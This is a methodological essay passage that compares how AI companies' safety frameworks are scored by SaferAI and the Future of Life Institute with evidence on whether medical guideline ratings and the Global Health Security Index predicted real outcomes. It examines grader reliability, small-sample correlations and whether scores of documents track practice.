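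This procedure can catch mistakes. It also helps with ranking, because one person first scored all twelve companies on each criterion, so a company didn't lose points by drawing a harsher grader than its rivals. But it doesn't measure reliability, because the reviewers saw the first person's score before forming their own view and may have accepted scores they wouldn't have given themselves. The comparable figure in medicine would be an ICC calculated after the graders had met and settled their differences, which would be weak evidence of what another team would have decided.

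Stelling and colleagues report no intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of how closely graders agree, in their account of the method and its limitations. They say that the scoring involves judgment, that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree when a company's wording is ambiguous. Another team could score the twelve frameworks without looking at SaferAI's results, calculate an ICC, and then use SaferAI's published reasons to find out why any scores differed.

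Until someone does this, the reliability of the total scores depends on what kind of errors graders make. Suppose each of a company's 65 scores contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the criteria have equal weight. Most of the errors cancel, and the total has an error of only

15 / √65 = 1.9 points.

The twelve published totals have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. If each total had an error of 1.9 points, its reliability would be about 0.95, and the difference between two companies would have an error of about 2.6 points. That is more than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI but far less than the 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

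Errors may not be independent, though. A grader who finds one company's document well organized may read all of its ambiguous passages generously, and adding more criteria won't average that out. If such impressions added an error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each company's total, the reliability would fall to about 0.57. Both error sizes are invented, and the published scores don't show which is closer to the truth, but a second set of scores from an independent team would.

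### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to the medical model, because several experts grade the same companies. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it sent seven reviewers a file of evidence on nine companies, collected up to June 3. The reviewers gave letter grades in up to six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score.

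Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The letter grades are less precise than these scores, and the institute's report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate an ICC or see how far apart the grades were. A published C could mean that every reviewer found the framework mediocre or that they disagreed sharply, because grades of B+, C and D- average 2.0, the same as three Cs.

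The reliability of a domain score also depends on how many people graded the domain, which varied because reviewers skipped domains outside their field. The winter 2025 edition required at least three grades for a domain score. If one expert's grades had an ICC of 0.4, the average of three would have an ICC of 0.67 and the average of seven 0.82.

The written comments contain a few hints of disagreement. On governance, the institute says that reviewers "diverged" over companies that had disclosed very little. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information, which is also a common problem in grading frameworks. SaferAI has a rule that a practice the company doesn't mention scores 0%. The institute let each reviewer decide, and acknowledges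 a tension between letting experts use their own judgment and keeping their grades consistent.

Changes in the panel make it harder to interpret changes in the grades. Six reviewers took part in the summer 2025 edition and eight in the winter edition. Two of those eight left before the next edition, and one new reviewer joined. Over these three editions, the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C to C+ to B-. The last rise came after Anthropic replaced its framework with a version that one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new version may have been better in other respects, or the new panel may have been more lenient. If the institute published the individual grades with the names removed, readers could check whether the reviewers who stayed had raised the grades they gave.

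### Where the AI indexes disagree

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the three most recent editions of the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Company | SaferAI, frameworks | Institute, frameworks, winter 2025 | Institute, frameworks, summer 2026 | Institute, overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | 1.32 |
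| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 0.65 |

SaferAI's ranking and the institute's summer 2026 ranking of frameworks differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Each of these two companies is one place away from its position in the other ranking, so Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.90.

That is less impressive than it looks, because there are only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, five match SaferAI's ranking at least this well, so a random ordering would do so about 4% of the time.

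The winter 2025 grades are a fairer comparison, because the institute collected that evidence before Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored. Their correlation with SaferAI's scores is 0.58. The institute gave three companies a C+ and two a D+. Depending on how the companies would rank within each group, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. For the summer 2025 grades, which also contain ties, the correlation is 0.87. Five companies are too few to measure the agreement precisely.

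The two indexes are also not independent, because the institute's panel uses SaferAI's indicators and, in the summer 2026 edition, evidence that SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the panel might well overlook it too, and the shared mistake would look like agreement.

Another index, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, covers what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite its overall scores for two companies, 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. These scores put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, as the institute's grades do. A rank correlation would mean little here, because with two companies it can only be 1 or −1.

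Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each index measures. SaferAI scores only the commitments in a framework, whereas the others give credit for things like safety research and reports on individual models. Meta commits more explicitly to modeling risks and to monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind uses more discretionary wording. These differences could easily account for the gap with AI Lab Watch and with the institute's overall scores, and the rankings can differ in this way without either index being wrong.

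That explanation doesn't work for the institute's separate grade for frameworks, which covers the same four dimensions as SaferAI's study. In winter 2025, the panel graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta and the same as Anthropic. Reviewers could choose their own weights, but weights alone can't produce those grades from SaferAI's scores. Google DeepMind leads Meta only in risk treatment, by 7 points, so putting more weight on that dimension does move it ahead. But it trails Anthropic by 14 points in the same dimension and never leads Anthropic in the other three. Any weights that put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta therefore put it at least twice as far behind Anthropic.

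The panel's members must have judged some of the contents differently from SaferAI, unless their letter scale compressed the differences at the top. By summer 2026 the panel's grades had moved closer to SaferAI's pattern, with Google DeepMind two steps below Anthropic and one above Meta. The reviewers' comments in that edition suggest that they still disagreed with SaferAI more about what matters than about the facts. They praised Meta's threat modeling, as SaferAI had, and criticized Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority, which SaferAI had also marked down. But they still ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, and credited it with a sound method for matching security levels to risks.

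## Whether highly rated medical guidelines lead to better care

Graders can agree on a guideline's score even if the score is a poor predictor of what happens to patients. A guideline's effect on patients depends on whether its advice is sound, whether clinicians follow it, and whether the recommended care helps the patients who get it. A guideline can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, since clinicians may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

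Several small studies have tested whether guidelines with higher scores for their methods give sounder advice, and most found little or no relationship. No published study appears to have tested whether AGREE or AGREE II scores predict how closely clinicians follow a guideline or how their patients fare.

### Five guidelines for injured workers

The most detailed test of soundness began after California law required the state's workers' compensation system, which pays to treat injured employees, to adopt a guideline for deciding which treatments to cover. Nuckols, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable to a Panel*, evaluated the candidates, which were 73 documents on disorders of the spine, arms and legs. Only five met their basic requirements, which included a systematic review of the literature, a development team from several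 professions and a plan for regular updates. Two of the five came from medical societies and three from commercial publishers.

Two appraisers scored the five guidelines with the original AGREE. A panel of eleven clinicians, including surgeons, chiropractors, occupational physicians and a physical therapist, then judged the advice itself. All eleven said they viewed guidelines favorably. They considered 16 topics, such as when surgery is appropriate for carpal tunnel syndrome and how much physical therapy to give for back problems. For each topic, they rated from 1 to 9 how well the guideline's advice matched their own understanding of the evidence, or their expert opinion where good evidence was lacking. They rated alone, met for a day to discuss their disagreements, and rated again. Advice counted as valid if the median rating was at least 7 and the panel was not sharply split.

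| Guideline | AGREE score for rigour (0 to 1) | Topics covered | Topics judged valid | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine (ACOEM) | 0.88 | 12 | 6 (50%) | Valid |
| McKesson | 0.88 | 14 | 6 (43%) | Uncertain |
| Intracorp | 0.83 | 16 | 1 (6%) | Not valid |
| American Academy of Orthopedic Surgeons (AAOS) | 0.81 | 5 | 2 (40%) | Valid |
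| Official Disability Guidelines | 0.81 | 14 | 5 (36%) | Uncertain |

Intracorp's guideline scored higher for rigour than the orthopedic surgeons', but the panel rejected Intracorp's overall and accepted the surgeons'. ACOEM's guideline scored only 0.05 higher than Intracorp's, yet the panel endorsed half of ACOEM's topics and only one of Intracorp's sixteen.

Across all five guidelines, the panel rated 20 of the 61 covered topics as valid, 36 as uncertain and five, all from Intracorp's guideline, as not valid. The low percentages therefore mostly reflect the panel's uncertainty, not a judgment that the advice was wrong. In their closing statements, seven of the eleven panelists called all five guidelines barely satisfactory.

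Their judgments also varied a lot within each document. Across the five guidelines, they endorsed 11 of 19 topics on surgery (58%) but only 5 of 25 on physical therapy (20%). A guideline gets one rigour score for all its advice, so readers can't tell from the score that the sections on physical therapy are weaker.

Nuckols and colleagues suggest that commercial influence may explain Intracorp's result, because they say it was the only guideline with an imperfect AGREE score for editorial independence. In their table, Intracorp did have the lowest score, 0.75, but the Official Disability Guidelines also fell short of perfect, at 0.92. The explanation is plausible, but one rejected guideline isn't enough to confirm it, and editorial independence is the domain on which medical graders agree least.

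### What the panel study can and can't show

Five guidelines are very few, and all five scored high. Their rigour scores run from 0.81 to 0.88, which leaves almost no differences for the panel's verdicts to track. The standard formula for a restricted range shows how much this matters. Suppose that the correlation between rigour and soundness is 0.6 across all guidelines, and that researchers study only a top group whose scores are a quarter as spread out. Within that group, the correlation would be

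(0.6 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.6² × 0.25²) = 0.18,

which nobody could distinguish from zero with five guidelines. In fact, the two guidelines with the highest rigour scores also had the two highest shares of valid topics. The study therefore shows that a high AGREE score doesn't guarantee sound advice, but not that rigour is irrelevant to it. People comparing the leading AI companies face the same problem, because scores that separate strong frameworks from weak ones may still be useless for choosing among the strongest.

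The study also measured panelists' opinions, not patients' health. The panelists did not do a new literature review, knew who had written each guideline, and saw the AGREE scores before their final ratings. They seem to have distrusted the commercial publishers, since they rated McKesson's guideline nearly as well as ACOEM's topic by topic but worse overall. Some of the physicians were unfamiliar with chiropractic treatment of the arms and legs, but excluding the chiropractic topics raises the share of valid advice only from 33% to 36%.

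Still, the judgments of a panel like this deserve some weight. Nuckols and colleagues adapted a method developed by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles. Separate panels using that method on the same topics have reached similar conclusions, and one panel's judgments about surgery predicted the results of later randomized trials. But nobody had validated the method for judging guidelines.

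### Checking the advice against the evidence

Other researchers compared guidelines with the medical literature instead of asking a panel. Nuckols and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Watine and colleagues in *Clinical Chemistry*, which found that guidelines with better methods did not agree more closely with a systematic review of the evidence. Watine and Bunting (2008) studied guidelines on screening for colorectal cancer with a test for hidden blood in the stool, and stated their conclusion in the title, *Mass colorectal cancer screening: Methodological quality of practice guidelines is not related to their content validity*. But they apparently found the guidelines equally valid, even where the recommendations differed. If all the guidelines are equally valid, no score can predict which are more valid, so this result is weak evidence against AGREE.

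*How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* (McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues, 2007) examined the evidence cited in prominent guidelines on diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood lipids from the United States, Canada and Europe. Seven of the nine guidelines chosen linked their recommendations to specific studies, which left 338 recommendations for reducing cardiovascular risk to analyze. Of these, 231 cited a randomized trial or a systematic review of such trials. In only 105 of the 231, or 31% of all 338 recommendations, the best study cited was well conducted, measured an outcome that matters to patients, and applied to the patients the recommendation covered.

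The most common problem was that the trial had studied different patients. For example, one guideline recommended the drug spironolactone for people with high blood pressure. It cited a sound trial, but the trial's 1,663 patients had advanced heart failure, and their average blood pressure was normal. The next most common problem was that the trial had measured something like cholesterol or blood sugar rather than heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

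Such extrapolation can lead doctors to expose patients to risks without the expected benefit. McAlister and colleagues describe a 2003 guideline that recommended statins for patients with chronic kidney disease, including those whose kidneys had failed, based on trials that had excluded patients with kidney failure. A later trial of 1,255 dialysis patients with diabetes found that a statin did not reduce cardiovascular events and deaths, and unexpectedly raised the risk of stroke.

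McAlister and colleagues also scored the guidelines with AGREE. The correlation between the score for rigour of development and the share of trial-based recommendations with high-quality evidence was −0.03. But with only seven guidelines, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The shares also differed little between guidelines, ranging from 37% to 51%.

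A cautious recommendation based on weak evidence may well be the best one available, so the quality of the evidence does not fully determine whether the advice is sound. McAlister and colleagues accept that guideline developers must sometimes make recommendations without good trials, and ask only that they be open about it.

### Signs that methods matter

One study, *The relation between methods and recommendations in clinical practice guidelines for hypertension and hyperlipidemia*, did find links between methods and advice when it compared 33 guidelines on high blood pressure and high blood lipids. Instead of AGREE, it used eight criteria of its own, such as whether the developers searched for evidence systematically and weighed benefits against risks. Only six guidelines met five or more of them.

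Developers of cholesterol guidelines who used weaker methods tended to recommend treating more people. Ten of the 13 guidelines without a systematic search set a low threshold for drug treatment, compared with none of the three with one. All six guidelines whose developers had not weighed benefits against risks set a low threshold, compared with four of the ten whose developers had. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers tested seven criteria on just 16 guidelines, so some of the findings could be due to chance. For high blood pressure, they found no association between the methods and the treatment threshold.

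These results suggest that the methods used to develop a guideline can affect its advice, at least on one subject. They don't show that the more careful developers were right, because the researchers didn't check which threshold was better for patients.

### Sound advice in low-scoring guidelines

A low score can also be misleading. *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community* (Kredo, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 30 guidelines from 13 countries. Two reviewers scored them with AGREE II. The researchers also compared their content with key recommendations from reference guidelines, mostly those of the World Health Organization (WHO). An HIV treatment guideline, for example, could earn up to 25 points for advice such as when to start therapy and which drugs to use first.

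The scores for rigour were very low, with a median of 14 out of 100 and a maximum of 44, but much of the advice was good. Draft HIV guidelines from Zimbabwe and Lesotho matched more than 80% of the WHO's key recommendations, although no HIV guideline in the study scored above 30 for rigour. For diarrhea in children, the guidelines of Zimbabwe, South Africa and Malawi each matched 80% of the WHO's key recommendations, although none in that group scored above 20 for rigour.

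Kredo and colleagues think that many health ministries based their recommendations on reference guidelines such as the WHO's but didn't say so. Had they cited their source, they would have scored higher for the same advice. The scores therefore measured documentation fairly, but a doctor who used them to decide which guidelines to trust would have rejected some good ones. SaferAI's scores could similarly underrate a careful company with a brief framework.

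A guideline's advice also goes out of date while its score stays the same. Tanzania's 2005 HIV guideline still recommended the drug stavudine as a first choice, which was outdated by the time of the study. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim, 2006) cites an estimate, based on 17 American guidelines, that no more than 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and about half were outdated after 5.8 years. AGREE II has an item on whether the developers describe a procedure for updating the guideline, but a grader can give full marks without knowing whether anyone will follow the procedure.

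### Whether clinicians follow guidelines and patients benefit

Studies of AGREE scores cover only the advice that guidelines give. To learn whether the scores predict anything more, researchers would have to compare how often clinicians followed guidelines with different scores, or how much their patients improved. None of the work described here does this, and no such study seems to exist elsewhere. This is surprising, since versions of AGREE have been in use since 2003.

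Many studies have examined why clinicians depart from guidelines in general, and much of this research points to factors outside the text. *Clinical Practice Guidelines as a quality strategy* (European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, 2019) describes a German study in which family doctors who knew about guidelines were no more inclined to follow them than doctors who didn't, and sometimes less. In France, doctors who liked guidelines were more likely to have heard of particular ones but not clearly more likely to apply them. Swiss doctors mentioned lack of time, old habits and patients with several diseases as obstacles. Adherence can also fade. More than a year after the effort to introduce a guideline, it had declined in about half of the cases that one review examined.

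Some features of the text seem to help. For instance, clinicians accept simple guidelines more readily than complicated ones. AGREE's applicability domain covers some of these features, giving developers points for discussing costs and obstacles. If any part of an AGREE score predicts adherence, it may be this one. But otherwise good guidelines often score poorly on it. The five guidelines in the California study scored between 0.17 and 0.72 for applicability, though all scored at least 0.81 for rigour.

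Other studies examine whether care improves when a health system introduces a guideline. *Appraisal Tools for Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Siering, Eikermann and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of 235 studies of ways to develop, distribute and promote guidelines. Of these studies, 86.6% reported improvements in care, but they were of low quality, according to the review. The evidence on patients' health is weaker than the evidence on what clinicians do. The European Observatory found significant benefits in some studies, such as better control of blood pressure, and no effect or an unclear one in others. It counts the effect of guidelines on patient outcomes among the most important gaps in knowledge.

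Even a strong result from such studies would not validate the scores, because the studies don't compare highly rated guidelines with poorly rated ones. They compare care before and after a guideline, or with and without it. If ten guidelines had very different AGREE scores but each reduced complications by 10%, every study of their introduction would show a benefit, but the scores would be unrelated to its size. Similarly, evidence that AI companies with a framework cause less harm than companies without one would not show that a framework graded B protects people better than one graded D.

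The way a health system introduces a guideline may matter more than the guideline's score. A 2017 American review found that checking clinicians' work and giving them feedback generally improved both care and patients' health, as did visits from trained educators. Reminders improved care only sometimes and generally did not improve patients' health. However, a 2016 review for the German health ministry looked at many of the same methods and found the evidence inconclusive for all of them.

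### One checklist, two results

The WHO's surgical safety checklist shows how the same text can be followed by very different results. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later counts the instruments and sponges.

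In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on eight hospitals in eight cities around the world that introduced a surgical safety checklist. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 afterwards. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, and published the results in the same journal.

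| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario, the adjusted odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The Ontario data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none, but not with an effect as large as the one reported in 2009.

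The checklist's wording can't explain much of this difference. Most Ontario hospitals used a Canadian adaptation, but a grader would have scored it much like the original. How hospitals used the checklist is a more likely cause. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams trained the staff and watched operations. Even so, the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six tracked safety measures rose only from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but these were self-reports, and a team can tick every box without having the conversation that the checklist is supposed to prompt. Ontario's patients also faced a lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

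The design of the first study may also explain part of the difference. Hospitals that are trying to improve often change several things at once, and a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect, not the effect of the new measure alone. Oxman and colleagues cite a review of continuous quality improvement programs in which 41 of 43 single-site before-and-after studies found improvements, as did most of the 13 multi-site studies, but none of the three randomized trials did. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't settle how well the checklist works, but it covered most of the province's surgical hospitals rather than a few volunteers.

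Like the Ontario hospitals, an AI company that copies a competitor's commitment gets the wording and the grade that goes with it, but not necessarily the trained staff and habits that made the commitment work elsewhere.

### What AGREE was built to measure

Defenders of AGREE can reply that much of this evidence tests it for something it was not designed to do. The AGREE II manual, *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (AGREE Next Steps Consortium, 2009), describes it as a tool for assessing how rigorously and openly developers made a guideline. None of its items covers whether a recommendation is correct.

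AGREE is typical in this respect. Siering and colleagues compared 40 tools for appraising guidelines. Only six covered whether the developers had reported study results correctly and whether those results supported the recommendations. Eight covered whether the patients in the studies resembled those the recommendations were for. A mismatch between these two groups was the most common fault that McAlister and colleagues found.

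The defense is fair, but the manual encourages more ambitious uses. It defines a guideline's quality partly as confidence that the recommendations are valid and practical, and it offers the tool to clinicians deciding whether to adopt a guideline and to officials deciding which ones to recommend. Those people want to know whether the advice is good, and many of them will take a high score to mean that it is.

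A better argument for AGREE is that openness lets other people check the advice. McAlister and colleagues could trace recommendations to their evidence only in the seven guidelines that cited it. Because the developers had named the trial behind the spironolactone advice, McAlister and colleagues were able to discover that it had studied the wrong patients. A high score for rigour often means that an expert can check the advice in this way, though the advice may still be unsound.

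### A second tool for the recommendations

The developers of AGREE II have since accepted that it needs to be supplemented by a second tool. Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues (2020) introduced that tool, AGREE-REX (Recommendations Excellence), in *Development and Validation of a Tool*. They cite the California study as one reason for it, but mistakenly say that Nuckols and colleagues used AGREE II, which did not yet exist. Graders use AGREE-REX to judge whether a guideline's recommendations are credible and practical. They consider, for example, whether the evidence concerns the right patients, whether the outcomes matter to those patients, and whether local services have the resources to follow the recommendations.

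To test an 11-item draft of AGREE-REX, Brouwers and colleagues recruited 322 volunteers, including guideline developers, clinicians and researchers. Two volunteers graded each of 161 guidelines, and two members of the research staff separately scored all 161 with AGREE II. The correlation between the overall AGREE-REX score and the AGREE II score for rigour was 0.27, so differences in rigour account for only about 7% of the variation in AGREE-REX scores. Correlations with the other AGREE II domains ranged from 0.10 for clarity of presentation to 0.43 for applicability. This is the largest comparison of the quality of guidelines' methods with the quality of their recommendations, and the weak relationship fits the results of smaller studies.

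AGREE-REX scores correlated much more strongly with the volunteers' overall ratings of how practical (0.81) and how credible (0.76) the recommendations were. Brouwers and colleagues take this as support for the tool. But the same volunteers gave both sets of ratings, and someone who liked a guideline would probably have scored it well on both. The researchers say there is no accepted outside measure of good recommendations, so they did not test the tool against one. They also did not compare its scores with patients' health.

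The new tool also had a reliability problem. Its predicted reliability was 0.69 for the average of five graders and 0.47 for two, which implies about 0.31 for one by the Spearman-Brown formula. The volunteers had written instructions but no training, so practice might help. Still, the figures fit the pattern in the earlier studies, where graders agreed more about how developers searched the literature than about whether to recommend the guideline.

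The draft asked graders to rate each item twice, once for whether the guideline documented something, such as patients' preferences, and once for whether the developers had used it in forming their recommendations. The second rating should matter more, because a guideline group can survey patients and publish the results without using them. But the two ratings had a correlation above 0.90, and most participants either disliked having two scales or couldn't tell them apart. Apparently, graders couldn't tell from the document alone whether the preferences it reported had influenced the developers.

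## Whether ratings of preparedness predicted performance in a real test

Clinicians use medical guidelines every day, so researchers can soon see what happens when someone follows one. An AI safety framework is more like an emergency plan, which may sit unused for years before an event tests it. In three other fields, outsiders made an assessment in advance and someone later examined the results. Countries received scores for pandemic preparedness shortly before COVID-19, inspectors accredit hospitals, and the US government approved BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

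### Scoring 195 countries

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers answered 140 questions about each country, using only public information. The questions fell into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability and government effectiveness.

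The average score on the first Global Health Security Index was 40.2 out of 100. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States came first with 83.5 but ranked 19th for its risk environment.

This was close to text-only grading, although the index gave some credit for practice. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries, lists exercising response plans as 13.7% of the response category. But NTI found that fewer than 5% of countries showed evidence of requiring annual tests of their emergency operations centers.

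A second edition followed in 2021, with 171 questions and the six categories weighted equally. The GHS Index's *Methodology* explains that 100 is the highest score the criteria allow and doesn't mean perfect security. Researchers collected the data for this edition between August 2020 and June 2021, during the pandemic, so only the 2019 scores are strictly forecasts.

### The first results

In early studies, countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index tended to report more COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, and found a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.37 for the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts and a country's officials jointly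 assess its capacities. The two ratings agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.82, but neither predicted which countries would report fewer deaths.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, a study of wealthy countries only, reached a similar conclusion. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020, and in all of them higher scores were associated with worse results.

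Goldschmidt then followed 20 European countries for longer. Their scores stayed the same, but the correlation with reported deaths per person changed sign:

| Date | Correlation between score and death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. The first wave had largely missed them, so their low death rates in mid-2020 were little evidence of how well they could cope with a large outbreak.

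### How the choice of outcome changed the answer

Reported deaths are a poor measure for comparing countries worldwide. A country with good laboratories and death records counts a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths, and the index gives points for those capacities. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed older people at much higher rates.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) measured the first problem in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After adjusting for national income, they found that a 10% higher index score was associated with a 10.6% higher rate of recording deaths.

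They then corrected the death rates one step at a time, using the first 300 days of the pandemic in each country. A 10% higher score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. When they replaced reported deaths with estimates that included unrecorded ones, it was associated with about 7% fewer deaths. When they also adjusted for age, the figure was about 10% fewer, though its confidence interval just reached zero.

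An earlier study, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, covered 183 countries up to the end of 2021. It used excess deaths, which are the deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, the researchers calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate.

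This can matter a lot. In an invented example, the reference rates are 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people under 60 and 12 per 1,000 people aged 60 or over.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share aged 60 or over | 30% | 5% |
| Excess deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Excess deaths per 1,000 people | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected deaths at the reference rates | 39,500 | 10,750 |
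| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.76 | 1.86 |

The country with the older population lost more people, but far fewer than expected for its age structure. If it also had the higher index score, adjusting for age would turn evidence against the index into evidence for it.

The real data changed in the same way:

| Outcome measure | Relationship with the index score |
|---|---|
| Excess deaths per person | Correlation of +0.11, which could be chance |
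| Comparative mortality ratio | Correlation of −0.39 |
| The same ratio, adjusted for national income | 0.21 lower for every 5 points |
| The same, with the WHO's estimates of excess deaths | 0.07 higher for every 5 points, which could be chance |
| The same, with *The Economist*'s estimates | 0.01 higher for every 5 points, which could be chance |

The average ratio worldwide was 1.79, so a reduction of 0.21 is fairly large. But the reduction appears only with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington. For countries with index scores below 40, IHME's estimates of excess deaths are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models.

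Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two seem to depend more on reported deaths, which are far too low in many poor countries. A study in Zambia that tested people after death found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. That finding is a good reason to distrust reported deaths, but it doesn't show that IHME's model estimated the missing ones correctly. If the model relies on national characteristics that resemble those in the index, that overlap produced part of the correlation.

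The study's main results used the index's 2021 scores, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results, so the timing of the second edition doesn't explain the findings. Several of the researchers worked at NTI, which helps produce the index, but they still reported the results from the WHO's and *The Economist*'s data that undercut their conclusion.

They also write that the index's makers intended it as an inventory of resources and plans, not as a prediction of how countries would respond in a crisis. This is a reasonable defense against the early studies, but it also limits how far the later ones count in the index's favor.

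### What the scores were measuring

Not every analysis of IHME's data supported the index. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used the data to study 177 countries up to September 2021, and also corrected for under-reporting and age. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation had a meaningful association with how many people caught the virus or how many of those died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

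The researchers' method may have understated how well the index predicted results. They first removed the part of each country's result that its wealth and other background conditions could explain, then compared the remainder with the country's unadjusted index score. If those conditions also accounted for half of the variation in scores, this procedure would find only half of the score's true association with the results. They also set a strict standard for statistical significance because they were testing 28 factors, which made a real association easier to miss.

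*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids missing death records by using only 59 countries with complete monthly data. It expresses excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older populations have more expected deaths. Across all 59 countries, those with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant.

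This suggests that much of the overall result came from the difference between richer and poorer countries. In Goldschmidt's European sample, national income predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69. Any relationship is harder to detect in smaller groups, though, so the index may still be useful among similar countries.

The parts of the index that had most to do with planning were not its best predictors. In the 2023 study, Ledesma and colleagues found these correlations with the age-adjusted ratio:

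| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the government | −0.60 |
| Risk environment as a whole | −0.59 |
| Having a national emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The risk environment was also the only category that still predicted lower mortality with both the WHO's and *The Economist*'s mortality estimates. The weak result for exercises is hard to interpret, because a requirement to hold exercises, or a record of having held one, doesn't show that officials practiced anything difficult.

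The United States illustrates the difference between having resources and using them. It had the highest overall score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had a lower mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues point to conflicting policies across states, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed public messages.

Some countries also did well for reasons the index barely covered. A briefing by PHCC, a public health communication center in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but not in island ones. Islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, but the index gave countries points for avoiding travel restrictions during earlier outbreaks. This followed international health rules at the time, but it did not help graders identify the countries best placed to exclude a new virus.

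### What the pandemic suggests about AI companies

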